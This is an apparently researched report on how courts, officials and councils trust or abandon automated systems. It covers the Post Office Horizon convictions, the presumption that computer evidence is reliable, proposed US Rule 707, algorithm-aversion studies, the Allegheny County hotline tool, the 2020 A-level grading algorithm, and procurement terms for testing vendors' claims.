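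Weeks before the trial, Jenkins had written an internal note about another bug that affected branch accounts. It was in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it can't have caused her shortfall. But the jurors might have wanted to know about the bug, because they had to decide how far to trust an engineer's general assurance about the software. The Post Office's lawyers and managers relied on Fujitsu's engineering without doing any of it, so the certainty trough would predict that they had the fewest doubts.

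### The advice of July 2013

Under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accounting firm Second Sight to investigate the complaints. In its interim report in July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it described defects that had affected 76 branches.

A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, gave his client written advice about Jenkins. In England, an expert witness's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying, and it includes disclosing facts that might undermine the expert's own opinion. Clarke concluded that Jenkins had breached this duty by leaving bugs he knew about out of his statements, and that the Post Office should not use him as an expert again.

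Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him, and he denied deliberately misleading anyone. Clarke's advice was a lawyer's opinion on the documents he had seen, and it doesn't settle that dispute.

The Post Office had its lawyers review past cases, and in some it sent Second Sight's report to the people convicted. It did not send them Clarke's advice, which explained why the Post Office's main expert could no longer testify. The convicted people's lawyers first saw that advice in November 2020. In the meantime, the Post Office had taken the warning seriously enough to largely stop prosecuting people on Horizon data. This protected it in future cases, but people like Misra still had criminal records. Green alleges in *The justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material* that Post Office lawyers used secret court hearings to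 keep material about the system from defendants.

### How the convictions fell

A civil court was the first to examine Horizon thoroughly. Some 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. Together they could afford experts and a long fight over documents, and they obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors, which defendants in the criminal courts had generally lacked. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

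In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change those accounts from outside without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fraser likened the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office had not called Jenkins to give evidence, although its own expert relied on information from him.

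A civil judgment doesn't overturn a criminal conviction, so the sub-postmasters still needed the Court of Appeal to quash theirs. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that can send convictions back to the courts, referred dozens of cases. On 23 April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the court quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and that the prosecutions were "an affront to the conscience of the court". It upheld three convictions after finding that those cases had not depended on Horizon's data.

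Hundreds of other people had not appealed, and some didn't want to return to court. Parliament therefore quashed most of the remaining convictions in an Act that took effect on 24 May 2024. It was extraordinary for politicians to overturn convictions, and ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people too. But the courts had taken more than a decade after Misra's trial to overturn a few dozen convictions, and many of the sub-postmasters were old.

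Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published a first volume of findings in July 2025. He dealt mainly with the harm to victims and with compensation, and left the question of blame for later. But he concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation falsely maintained that its data was always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair.

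By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also announced an independent investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. London's Metropolitan Police is still leading a criminal investigation. Computer Weekly reports that a former Post Office general counsel faces a disciplinary case for allegedly failing to cooperate with the inquiry about giving oral evidence. The tribunal has certified only that she has a case to answer.

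### What ministers heard

The government owns the Post Office but leaves it to manage itself, so ministers who received complaints about Horizon generally asked the Post Office, which told them the system was robust. Ed Davey, the responsible minister from 2010 to 2012, at first declined to meet Bates but met him later in 2010. Davey told the inquiry in 2024 that he had believed the Post Office and his officials, and that the Post Office had misled him.

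Jo Swinson, the minister responsible when Second Sight reported, told the House of Commons on 9 July 2013 that the accountants had found no systemic problems. Clarke wrote his advice six days later, and she told the inquiry that nobody had informed her of it. In 2015 another minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, asked the Post Office's new chairman, Tim Parker, to take a fresh look at the matter. He commissioned a review by a senior barrister, who recommended further work on Horizon. Parker didn't give the minister the report, and later said he had kept it confidential on legal advice.

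Former ministers have an interest in saying that others deceived them. Still, the records support them to a fair extent, since the Post Office kept Clarke's advice even from the people it had convicted. But Computer Weekly had published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, before any of these three ministers took over. The ministers knew that people outside the Post Office disputed its account, and they kept asking the Post Office whether it was true.

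### The presumption that the computer works

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the output. In the late 1990s the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to Law Gazette. Parliament repealed it in 1999, the same year the Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches.

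The prosecution still has to prove guilt, but in many Horizon cases the missing money existed only as a difference between the cash in the branch and a figure in the software. If the court presumed the figure was right, it accepted that money was missing, and the sub-postmaster had to explain where it had gone or show that the software was at fault. The evidence for a fault was in Fujitsu's records. Supporters of reform, in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, point out that the accused is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system. The Court of Appeal said in 2021 that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof.

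The fact that most computers work most of the time doesn't justify the presumption, because prosecutors don't pick cases at random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 10,000 branches, 20 have a manager who steals and 20 others have a bug that creates a false shortfall. The software is right about 99.8 percent of the branches, so a court could safely presume it was right about a branch chosen at random. But the Post Office would investigate only the 40 branches with shortfalls, and the software is wrong about half of those. A court that relied on the software's overall record would convict 20 innocent people.

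In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the rule. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, tried to speed up the process. In February 2026 she proposed bringing back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, then withdrew the amendment after hearing the minister, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. On 10 March she proposed a more flexible version. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the judge was satisfied that it was reliable.

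She withdrew that amendment too, saying she trusted the minister, Baroness Levitt, to continue the work. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had left a meeting with the impression that Levitt was determined to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislation. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 without either amendment, leaving the presumption in place.

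Two successive governments had resisted removing the presumption for much the same reason. A Conservative minister said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so shifting the burden could impede prosecutors. His Labour successor warned of unnecessary delays. Baroness Kidron quoted both in a speech that Parallel Parliament reproduces. By March 2026 the Conservatives were in opposition, and their spokesman, Lord Keen, told the Lords that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear".

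### The American proposal

American federal courts have been considering a rule that would put the burden on the party offering the evidence. Under the existing Rule 702, a judge must find it more likely than not that an expert's testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. But that rule is about witnesses, and it doesn't clearly cover a program's output when nobody testifies as an expert. For instance, a police employee who ran a face recognition search might present the match in court without knowing how the software works.

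The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's tests to the output itself. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first draft for comment in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Association for Justice, a national lawyers' association, objected in its comment, *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), that the draft was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence, as it wrote in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026). In response to the worry that parties would use the rule to do without experts, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote that they can already do so, according to Law360's *Key Details To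 Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead with the rule for now. It had prepared a redraft that covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee planned to present this version to technology experts at its autumn meeting and would have to seek public comment again before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

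The redraft would have judges consider whether people independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether anyone had validated it in circumstances similar to the case. These are good questions about COMPAS or Horizon, but the rule probably wouldn't apply to either. The federal rules of evidence don't bind state courts such as Wisconsin's, and even in federal court they generally don't apply at sentencing. The redraft defines artificial intelligence as making "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and it is hard to describe Horizon that way because it added up transactions.

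### Would stricter rules have saved the sub-postmasters?

The argument for stricter admission rules is that the party relying on a system usually has better access to it, or to the company that runs it, than the accused does. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity, adds that artificial intelligence will make this problem worse. Other countries already have stricter rules. According to a letter from Levitt that Arbuthnot described to the Lords, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating digital evidence. Arbuthnot remarked that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. India is probably the best comparison because its law of evidence descends from England's, whereas French and German judges run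 trials quite differently from English judges.

Courts would be slower if prosecutors had to prove that every phone had stored its text messages correctly. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that ministers have suggested distinguishing such material from evidence that software itself generates. This would avoid most of the delay, though lawyers would then argue about which category a piece of evidence belonged in.

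A more serious difficulty for reformers is that courts had come to accept fairly weak proof under section 69. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for the shop's tills. If section 69 had survived, the Post Office could have asked someone like Jenkins to confirm that Horizon was working, and he would presumably have said much the same as he did at Misra's trial.

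Misra's case also shows that changing the presumption might have achieved little by itself. She disputed Horizon's reliability, she had an expert, and the jury heard Fujitsu's engineer, Jenkins, answer questions in person. Live questioning had helped Zilly because Brennan volunteered the limits of his product, but it didn't help Misra because her lawyers could not ask Jenkins about a bug they had never heard of. Early access to Fujitsu's error records would probably have helped her more than a new rule on the burden of proof.

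Chakrabarti's second amendment would have admitted computer evidence whenever nobody challenged it, so the software would still have gone untested when a defendant pleaded guilty. Many sub-postmasters had pleaded guilty, often because they saw no way to prove that the computer was wrong. Jo Hamilton, whose name is on the 2021 appeal, pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall at her village branch so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

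## Do people overreact when they see a system fail?

Most of the officials and judges described so far were slow to doubt a system, even given good evidence against it. Psychologists have also studied the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than the alternative. If officials are also prone to this, some withdrawals that look sensible may leave the public worse off.

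### Betting against the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, using application data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The first of the five studies had 361 participants. Some saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would count for the next ten students, and earned a dollar for each counted prediction that came close enough.

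People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. This also happened when groups of 410 and 1,036 people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and when 354 people chose between the model and another participant rather than between the model and themselves. Across the five studies, 83 percent of the people shown both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

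People who saw the model's results had some reason to lose confidence in it. In the largest study, people who skipped the first stage expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was closer but still too high. They misjudged how the model compared with them, because they expected to get about nine states right themselves and people actually got about two.

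The business school model wasn't very good either. It missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while people missed by about 27. Guessing 50 for every student would miss by about 25, if the students were spread evenly. A participant who had heard that the model was "sophisticated" could reasonably be disappointed in it, but would still have earned more by choosing it.

The size of the effect also varied a lot. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), the reported statistics imply an association of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of predictions and rejecting the model in the first study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. The model made about half as much error as people did in the airline studies, so participants may have been more forgiving because its advantage was obvious. This is only a guess, since the tasks and participants differed in other ways too.

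### A little control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to make people more willing to use an imperfect model. They asked participants to predict high school students' results on a maths test, and told them truthfully that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. In one study, 288 people chose between using the model's predictions and their own. Only 32 percent of those who had to accept the model's predictions unchanged chose the model, compared with 76 percent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

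In a later study with 816 people, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much participants could adjust a model's predictions. Among those who could change the predictions by 10 percentiles, 71 percent chose to use the model. The share was the same for those who could change them by five percentiles, and 68 percent for those who could change them by only two. Among those who could not change them at all, 47 percent chose the model. People who could adjust the model also made smaller errors on average, mainly because more of them used it.

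This is encouraging if the model is better than the people, as it was here. But adjusting a forecast by two percentiles does very little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so participants were accepting nearly the same model as before. A vendor may persuade a council in the same way, by assuring it that staff can always override the software, whether or not the software is any good. The council would still need to know how often staff override it and whether they are right when they do.

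### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers have found people giving more weight to advice they think comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had participants make an estimate, receive advice and then revise their answer. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when told it came from people. Other experiments in the paper found the same preference in forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive.

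The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants generally hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's results also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. Many people seem to start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it err, which fits the case of the officials who bought systems after a smooth demonstration.

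People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it is compared with. Logg and colleagues found that the preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm and their own estimate, rather than someone else's. People in the Dietvorst experiments also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. An elected member deciding whether software should assist a caseworker is comparing it with someone else's judgment, whereas the caseworker may feel that it is competing with her own.

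In Logg's last experiment, professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to use software. An agency that asks its most experienced staff whether to drop a system will want to look at their error rates as well as the system's.

Preferences may also depend on what people learn about the algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings from a range of settings. Given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm, people divided about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

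### Advice that officials already agree with

The experiments closer to government suggest that people can be selective about the advice they follow. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands. Each participant received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it.

The researchers found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert, either in the first experiment, with 605 people, or in the second, with 904. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a person. The researchers call this *selective adherence*, meaning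 that people follow advice when it matches a stereotype.

In the third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, the researchers this time found no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have recognised what the survey was testing, or may never have shared the other participants' bias. Without a similar survey from before the scandal, one can't tell which explanation is right.

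*‘Just like I thought’*, however, describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers followed advice selectively in a different sense. They trusted and followed recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system when these agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers could catch a bad recommendation that struck them as odd, but would be much less likely to catch one that repeated their own mistake.

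Studies of American judges show something similar in real decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research which found that judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It also cites a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

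### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what child welfare staff did when a real system gave them wrong scores. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child abuse hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool uses public records to predict whether a child will be the subject of another call or end up in care, and scores each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of going into care is high enough, the tool marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

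The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of the information behind the scores. Database searches had returned zeros where there should have been records. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but the tool gave some cases a mandatory flag by mistake and failed to flag others that should have had one. Researchers could not ethically feed wrong scores to a child abuse hotline on purpose, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to such errors. They examined 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

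Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it had marked wrongly. That is a real difference, particularly since overriding a flag required a supervisor, but staff still followed more than half of the wrong flags.

Staff did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Their choices also look sound in hindsight, because social workers went on to offer services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

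The staff had the advantage of hearing the calls themselves, and they could look up the public records that the tool had misread. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

This evidence may be weaker than it appears, because the researchers identified wrong scores by recalculating them afterwards, and a family's records can change as a case develops. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, staff would appear to have spotted a risk that nobody had yet recorded. The researchers think such changes affected the scores less than the faulty searches did. The recalculated score is also only the tool's estimate, which could be wrong about a child.

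The staff corrected many individual cases but apparently didn't notice that the tool was broken. The researchers say the staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. A hotline worker who overrides a strange score deals with that call and moves on to the next. The county can learn from her decision only if someone collects the overrides and asks why there are so many.

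### Officials who have taken a side

Algorithm aversion predicts that officials will be too quick to abandon software when they see it fail. Experiments on how policymakers use evidence suggest that those who already support a programme may be too slow to abandon it. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures to interpret, and the politicians tended to interpret them in line with their existing attitudes. More evidence strengthened this tendency, though the researchers had expected it to weaken.

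Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops held by two development banks. Participants revised their beliefs about a programme more after good news than after bad news, and gave too little weight to how uncertain the results were. An agency head who did the same would overreact to a successful pilot and underreact to a disappointing audit.

Politicians sometimes act on evidence. Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. When they told mayors about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments, their municipalities became about 10 percentage points more likely to send them. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and sending them doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake.

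These experiments were about policies rather than software, but they suggest that people will react differently to the same failure. A council member who never liked the cameras may treat one false match as decisive, while the police chief who asked for them may treat it as an early problem that can be fixed. Escalation of commitment makes the chief more likely to see it that way.

### What a laboratory task leaves out

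In Dietvorst's experiments, participants learned the right answer within seconds and could compare the model's errors with their own. Officials rarely get feedback like this. An agency that investigates a family may never know whether the child would have been safe without a visit. If it leaves a family alone, it may hear nothing unless something terrible happens.

The participants were also simply trying to earn money by predicting accurately. An official may reasonably care about other things, such as whether a person can understand and appeal a decision, or who suffers when it is wrong. An official who chooses a slightly less accurate caseworker over an automated system because the caseworker can explain her decisions is making a trade-off that the experiments could not record.

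People also have good reason to react more strongly to a software error than to a human one. A caseworker who misreads a payslip may affect one family, but a program with a bad rule repeats the mistake every time the rule applies, as the Australian government's income averaging did with hundreds of thousands of people. The business school model was far off for some students, but it had no single faulty rule for a participant to discover. A person therefore learns more from one absurd result from a benefits program than a participant does from a forecast that is off by 20 percentiles.

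Finally, the experimenters told participants the truth about the model. When Oshkosh's council found that Flock's map existed, it learned how far it could rely on the vendor's answers, as well as something about the product. A council that then distrusts the vendor's other claims is not showing algorithm aversion.

### How England graded its students in 2020

In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including the A-levels that most universities use to select students. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to have grades awarded anyway and to keep them broadly in line with previous years. In each subject, teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students from best to worst.

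Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so it used an algorithm to set them. For most classes, the algorithm worked out how many students should get each grade and then handed out the grades in the teachers' order. Leaving aside some adjustments, it calculated the share of students at each grade like this:

school's past share + (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for past students)

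The predictions came from the students' results in earlier exams. Suppose 10 percent of a school's chemistry students got an A in recent years and none got the top grade, A*. This year's 20 students did somewhat better in their earlier exams, which predicts As for 15 percent of them, compared with 10 percent of their predecessors. The formula adds that 5-point difference to the school's past 10 percent, which gives 15 percent, so the three students at the top of the teacher's list get As.

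The best student in that class can't get an A*, however good she is, unless the earlier results of the class as a whole raise the predicted share. If one student in 20 had usually failed, the lowest-ranked student may fail too, even if the teacher expected him to pass. The algorithm used the teacher's ranking of these students but not the teacher's grades.

The algorithm treated small classes differently because a few past students are a poor guide to the next few. Where a school had about five students or fewer in a subject, it used the teachers' grades, and for classes of up to about 15 it combined those grades with its usual method. This made statistical sense, but private schools tend to have smaller classes, so they benefited more from teachers' generous grades. The share of their entries graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2 points at comprehensive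 schools.

### What Ofqual knew

Ofqual had tested the algorithm by using it to reproduce the 2019 results. It matched roughly six in ten A-level grades, and its accuracy varied considerably between subjects. The test probably overstated how accurate the algorithm would be in 2020, when it had to rely on teachers to rank students correctly. There were no teachers' rankings for 2019, so Ofqual ranked students by their actual exam marks instead.

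Real exam grades are less certain than people assume, so six in ten is not as bad as it sounds. In 2018 Ofqual published research on how often a student would receive the same grade if a senior examiner marked the work. The probability was about 96 percent in maths but only about 52 percent in English language and literature. No method could have reproduced English grades very accurately, because they depended so much on the marker.

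In July 2020 the House of Commons Education Committee asked Ofqual to publish the details of its method so others could examine it. Ofqual published them on 13 August, the day students received their A-level grades. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts in the spring, but they objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. Ofqual had run serious tests, but outsiders could not discuss them until the grades were out.

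### Four days in August

On results day, about 39 percent of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. Students who had lost university places protested outside the education department. Scotland had already abandoned a similar method on 11 August, a week after publishing its results, but Williamson told *The Times* that in England there would be "no U-turn, no change". That Saturday, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them the same evening.

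On Monday 17 August, the government and Ofqual gave way and said students would receive their teacher's grade, or the algorithm's if it was higher. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". But the algorithm had kept results close to those of previous years, which was much of what his government had asked for. In 2019, 25.2 percent of A-level entries in England had received an A or A*. The algorithm raised this to 27.6 percent, and the reversal raised it to 38.1 percent.

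Several circumstances help explain why British ministers abandoned the grading algorithm in four days, when Australian ministers had resisted evidence against Robodebt for years. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, and many could find out what their teachers had recommended. Universities were about to fill their places, so many students would have missed out if ministers had waited for a review. The Scottish government had already backed down, which set a precedent. Ministers also had a complete set of alternative grades on file, much as Denver had a second baggage system, and using them did not require the government to repay money.

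### Was the reversal right?

The best argument for the reversal is that the algorithm could deny students a grade because of how other students at their school had done. A bright student at a school with poor past results had no exam in which to prove the algorithm wrong, and by the weekend she still had no settled way to appeal. Keeping the national totals steady did little to help her. The method also favoured small classes, which made it hard to defend as equal treatment.

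The argument against it is that nobody had shown that the teachers' grades were more accurate. Gill Wyness, an economist of education, found in 2016 that only 16 percent of university applicants achieved the grades their teachers had predicted across their best three A-levels, and 75 percent did worse. Teachers make those predictions months earlier, partly to help with applications, so they may be more optimistic than the grades submitted in 2020. But better students are unlikely to explain a rise of about 13 percentage points in top grades in a single year without exams.

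The new errors also harmed people who were harder to see, since none of them received a letter on 17 August saying they had lost something. Students whose teachers had graded strictly now competed with students whose teachers had been generous. Some popular courses had more successful applicants than places, so universities asked students to wait a year. Applicants from 2019 who reapplied had to compete with inflated grades.

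The government was probably right to back down, because it could not have built a fair appeals system in a few days and some students would have lost their places while it tried. These are reasons about deadlines and who would bear the errors, not evidence that teachers measured ability better. Both methods depended on teachers' judgement of who was better than whom, so the reversal might not have helped much if a teacher had underrated a student. In the months before results day, Ofqual and ministers could have compared the two methods' errors and decided which they preferred.

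### Compared with what?

As with ShotSpotter alerts and 911 calls, an official deciding whether to withdraw a system has to compare its errors with those of its replacement, even if the replacement is only what staff did before.

In an invented example, a hotline receives 1,000 calls, 100 of them about children in serious danger. With an automated tool, staff miss 20 of those children and needlessly investigate 45 other families. Without it, they miss 35 children and needlessly investigate 36 families. If a newspaper reports on one of the 45 families and the agency drops the tool, it will spare nine families an investigation but miss 15 more children. Some people might still prefer that, but they should know about both effects when they choose.

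When Allegheny County found the fault in its tool, it fixed the tool rather than dropping it, and the available figures support that decision. Before the tool, 18 percent of investigations led the county to offer the family services, and another 19 percent concerned families with a case already open. With the tool, including the period of wrong scores, these figures were 21 and 23 percent, while the overall share of calls that staff investigated hardly changed. Other things may have changed at the same time, and offering a service doesn't prove that a child needed it. But there is no sign that staff chose better before they had the tool than they did with it, even when some of its scores were wrong.

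However, some objections to an automated system don't depend on its accuracy. Robodebt demanded money without a lawful basis, so the government would have had to stop it even if income averaging had produced fewer mistakes than the old manual checks. Similarly, a council that never agreed to have residents' movements mapped still has reason to object to an accurate plate reader.

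## What can be settled before purchase so that claims can be tested?

Before Robodebt began, someone could have checked whether income averaging was lawful, and Oshkosh could have asked about the map before it signed its first contract with Flock. The easiest way to ask a vendor such questions is to send it a form.

### What vendors write on the form

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, has written such a form, called the AI FactSheet. Vendors use it to answer 23 open questions, including what a product is for, what data its developers trained it on and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies use the form, and the coalition keeps a searchable register of completed ones.

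For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analysed 39 completed forms. Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a way of measuring performance without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None reported an evaluation on a public dataset, which outsiders could have repeated.

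A vendor's failure to report test results matters more than the lack of public datasets. A vendor that reports no results either hasn't tested its product or has decided not to say how it did. A public dataset may look nothing like one city's building permits, so the city would learn more from a test on its own permits.

The vendors had reasons to treat the form as marketing, since they have to complete it to join the coalition and the register may be the first place a customer reads about them. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Another answered the question about performance by saying that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. Buyers would want to know that, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. Competitors can also read the forms, and vendors worried that public records laws would expose anything they sent an agency in private. Some vendors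 couldn't have answered fully because they build on another company's model and don't know what data it used. Buyers don't always press them for details. A city finance specialist told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works."

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form can still start a useful exchange between agency and vendor. For example, when a vendor writes that poor performance "totally depend[s] on the use case", an agency can describe its own use and ask again. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer in good faith because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. The researchers recommend adding audits, pilots and tests, and advise the coalition against certifying products based on the forms alone.

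This is plausible, but it rests on what the interviewees said. The researchers didn't follow purchases to see whether the later conversations produced better information. They also volunteered with the coalition while studying it, which gave them good access and perhaps some sympathy for its form. A follow-up question helps only if someone at the agency can judge the answer, and employees in the seven-city interviews often couldn't. An agency that can't judge the answers might do better to treat the blanks on the form as a list of things to test.

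### Terms that let a buyer check

An agency learns most from testing the product on its own past cases, drawn at random, while withholding the known outcomes from the vendor. New York, for instance, could have given its chatbot 300 real questions from business owners and had city lawyers check the answers. A chatbot that gets 10 percent of questions wrong would have almost no chance of answering all 300 correctly, but one that gets 1 percent wrong would do so about one time in 20. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out occasional errors. If the agency is looking for something rare, such as fraud, it will have to add known cases to the sample and then adjust the results for how often such cases actually occur.

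A test period can also uncover functions that nobody mentioned. An employee with full access to the product can open every menu and write down what each one does, and the vendor can sign the list. In Oshkosh, this would probably have revealed the map.

Hidden bias is harder to find in advance. A test on past cases can expose some of it before anyone suffers, so Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, is a little too pessimistic when she says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". But next year's applicants may differ from last year's, so an agency can't rely on the first test alone.

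A city can compare a product with current practice by having staff judge the same cases without seeing the product's answers. This doesn't work for products like gunshot detectors, because the sensors can't be tested on gunfire that has already happened. The city could instead install them in randomly chosen districts and compare those with the rest. Either way, the city has to start collecting figures on its existing practice before the product arrives and changes what staff do.

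After the purchase, officials need the system's records to check whether it still performs as it did in the test and whether staff follow the rules for using it. A contract can give the agency, its auditors and outside experts access to alerts, error reports and search logs. Such a term could have secured Chicago's ShotSpotter data for the city, and a similar term in the Post Office's contract with Fujitsu could have given defendants like Seema Misra access to the error records.

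Test results apply only to the version the agency tested. If the vendor replaces the model behind a chatbot, the earlier error rate may no longer apply, and an update could add a mapping function to a plate reader without a council vote. If the vendor must give notice of changes, officials know when their old results are out of date. This requirement is more useful if the agency may also refuse the new version until it has repeated the test.

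The right to leave without a penalty affects whether officials can act on what they find out about the product. The agency needs to be able to end the contract on set dates without a fee, take its data away in a usable form and go back to its old procedure. A package deal like Norwalk's would make the plate readers awkward to drop, however badly they performed.

### A stopping rule with numbers

Before a trial starts, an agency can write down what result would end it. This is the kind of minimum target that Simonson and Staw tested.

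Take an invented city whose staff flag 7 percent of benefit applications for investigation. Investigators find a real problem in 40 percent of those. A vendor says that its tool would raise this to 50 percent. The city could write the following into the contract:

> The trial ends on 30 June. The city will then stop using the tool, at no cost, unless (1) investigators found a real problem in at least 90 of the first 200 applications it flagged, (2) it flagged between 6 and 7 percent of all applications, and (3) the vendor gave 30 days' notice of every change to it. The city will stop at once if investigators find a real problem in fewer than 30 of the first 100 flagged applications.

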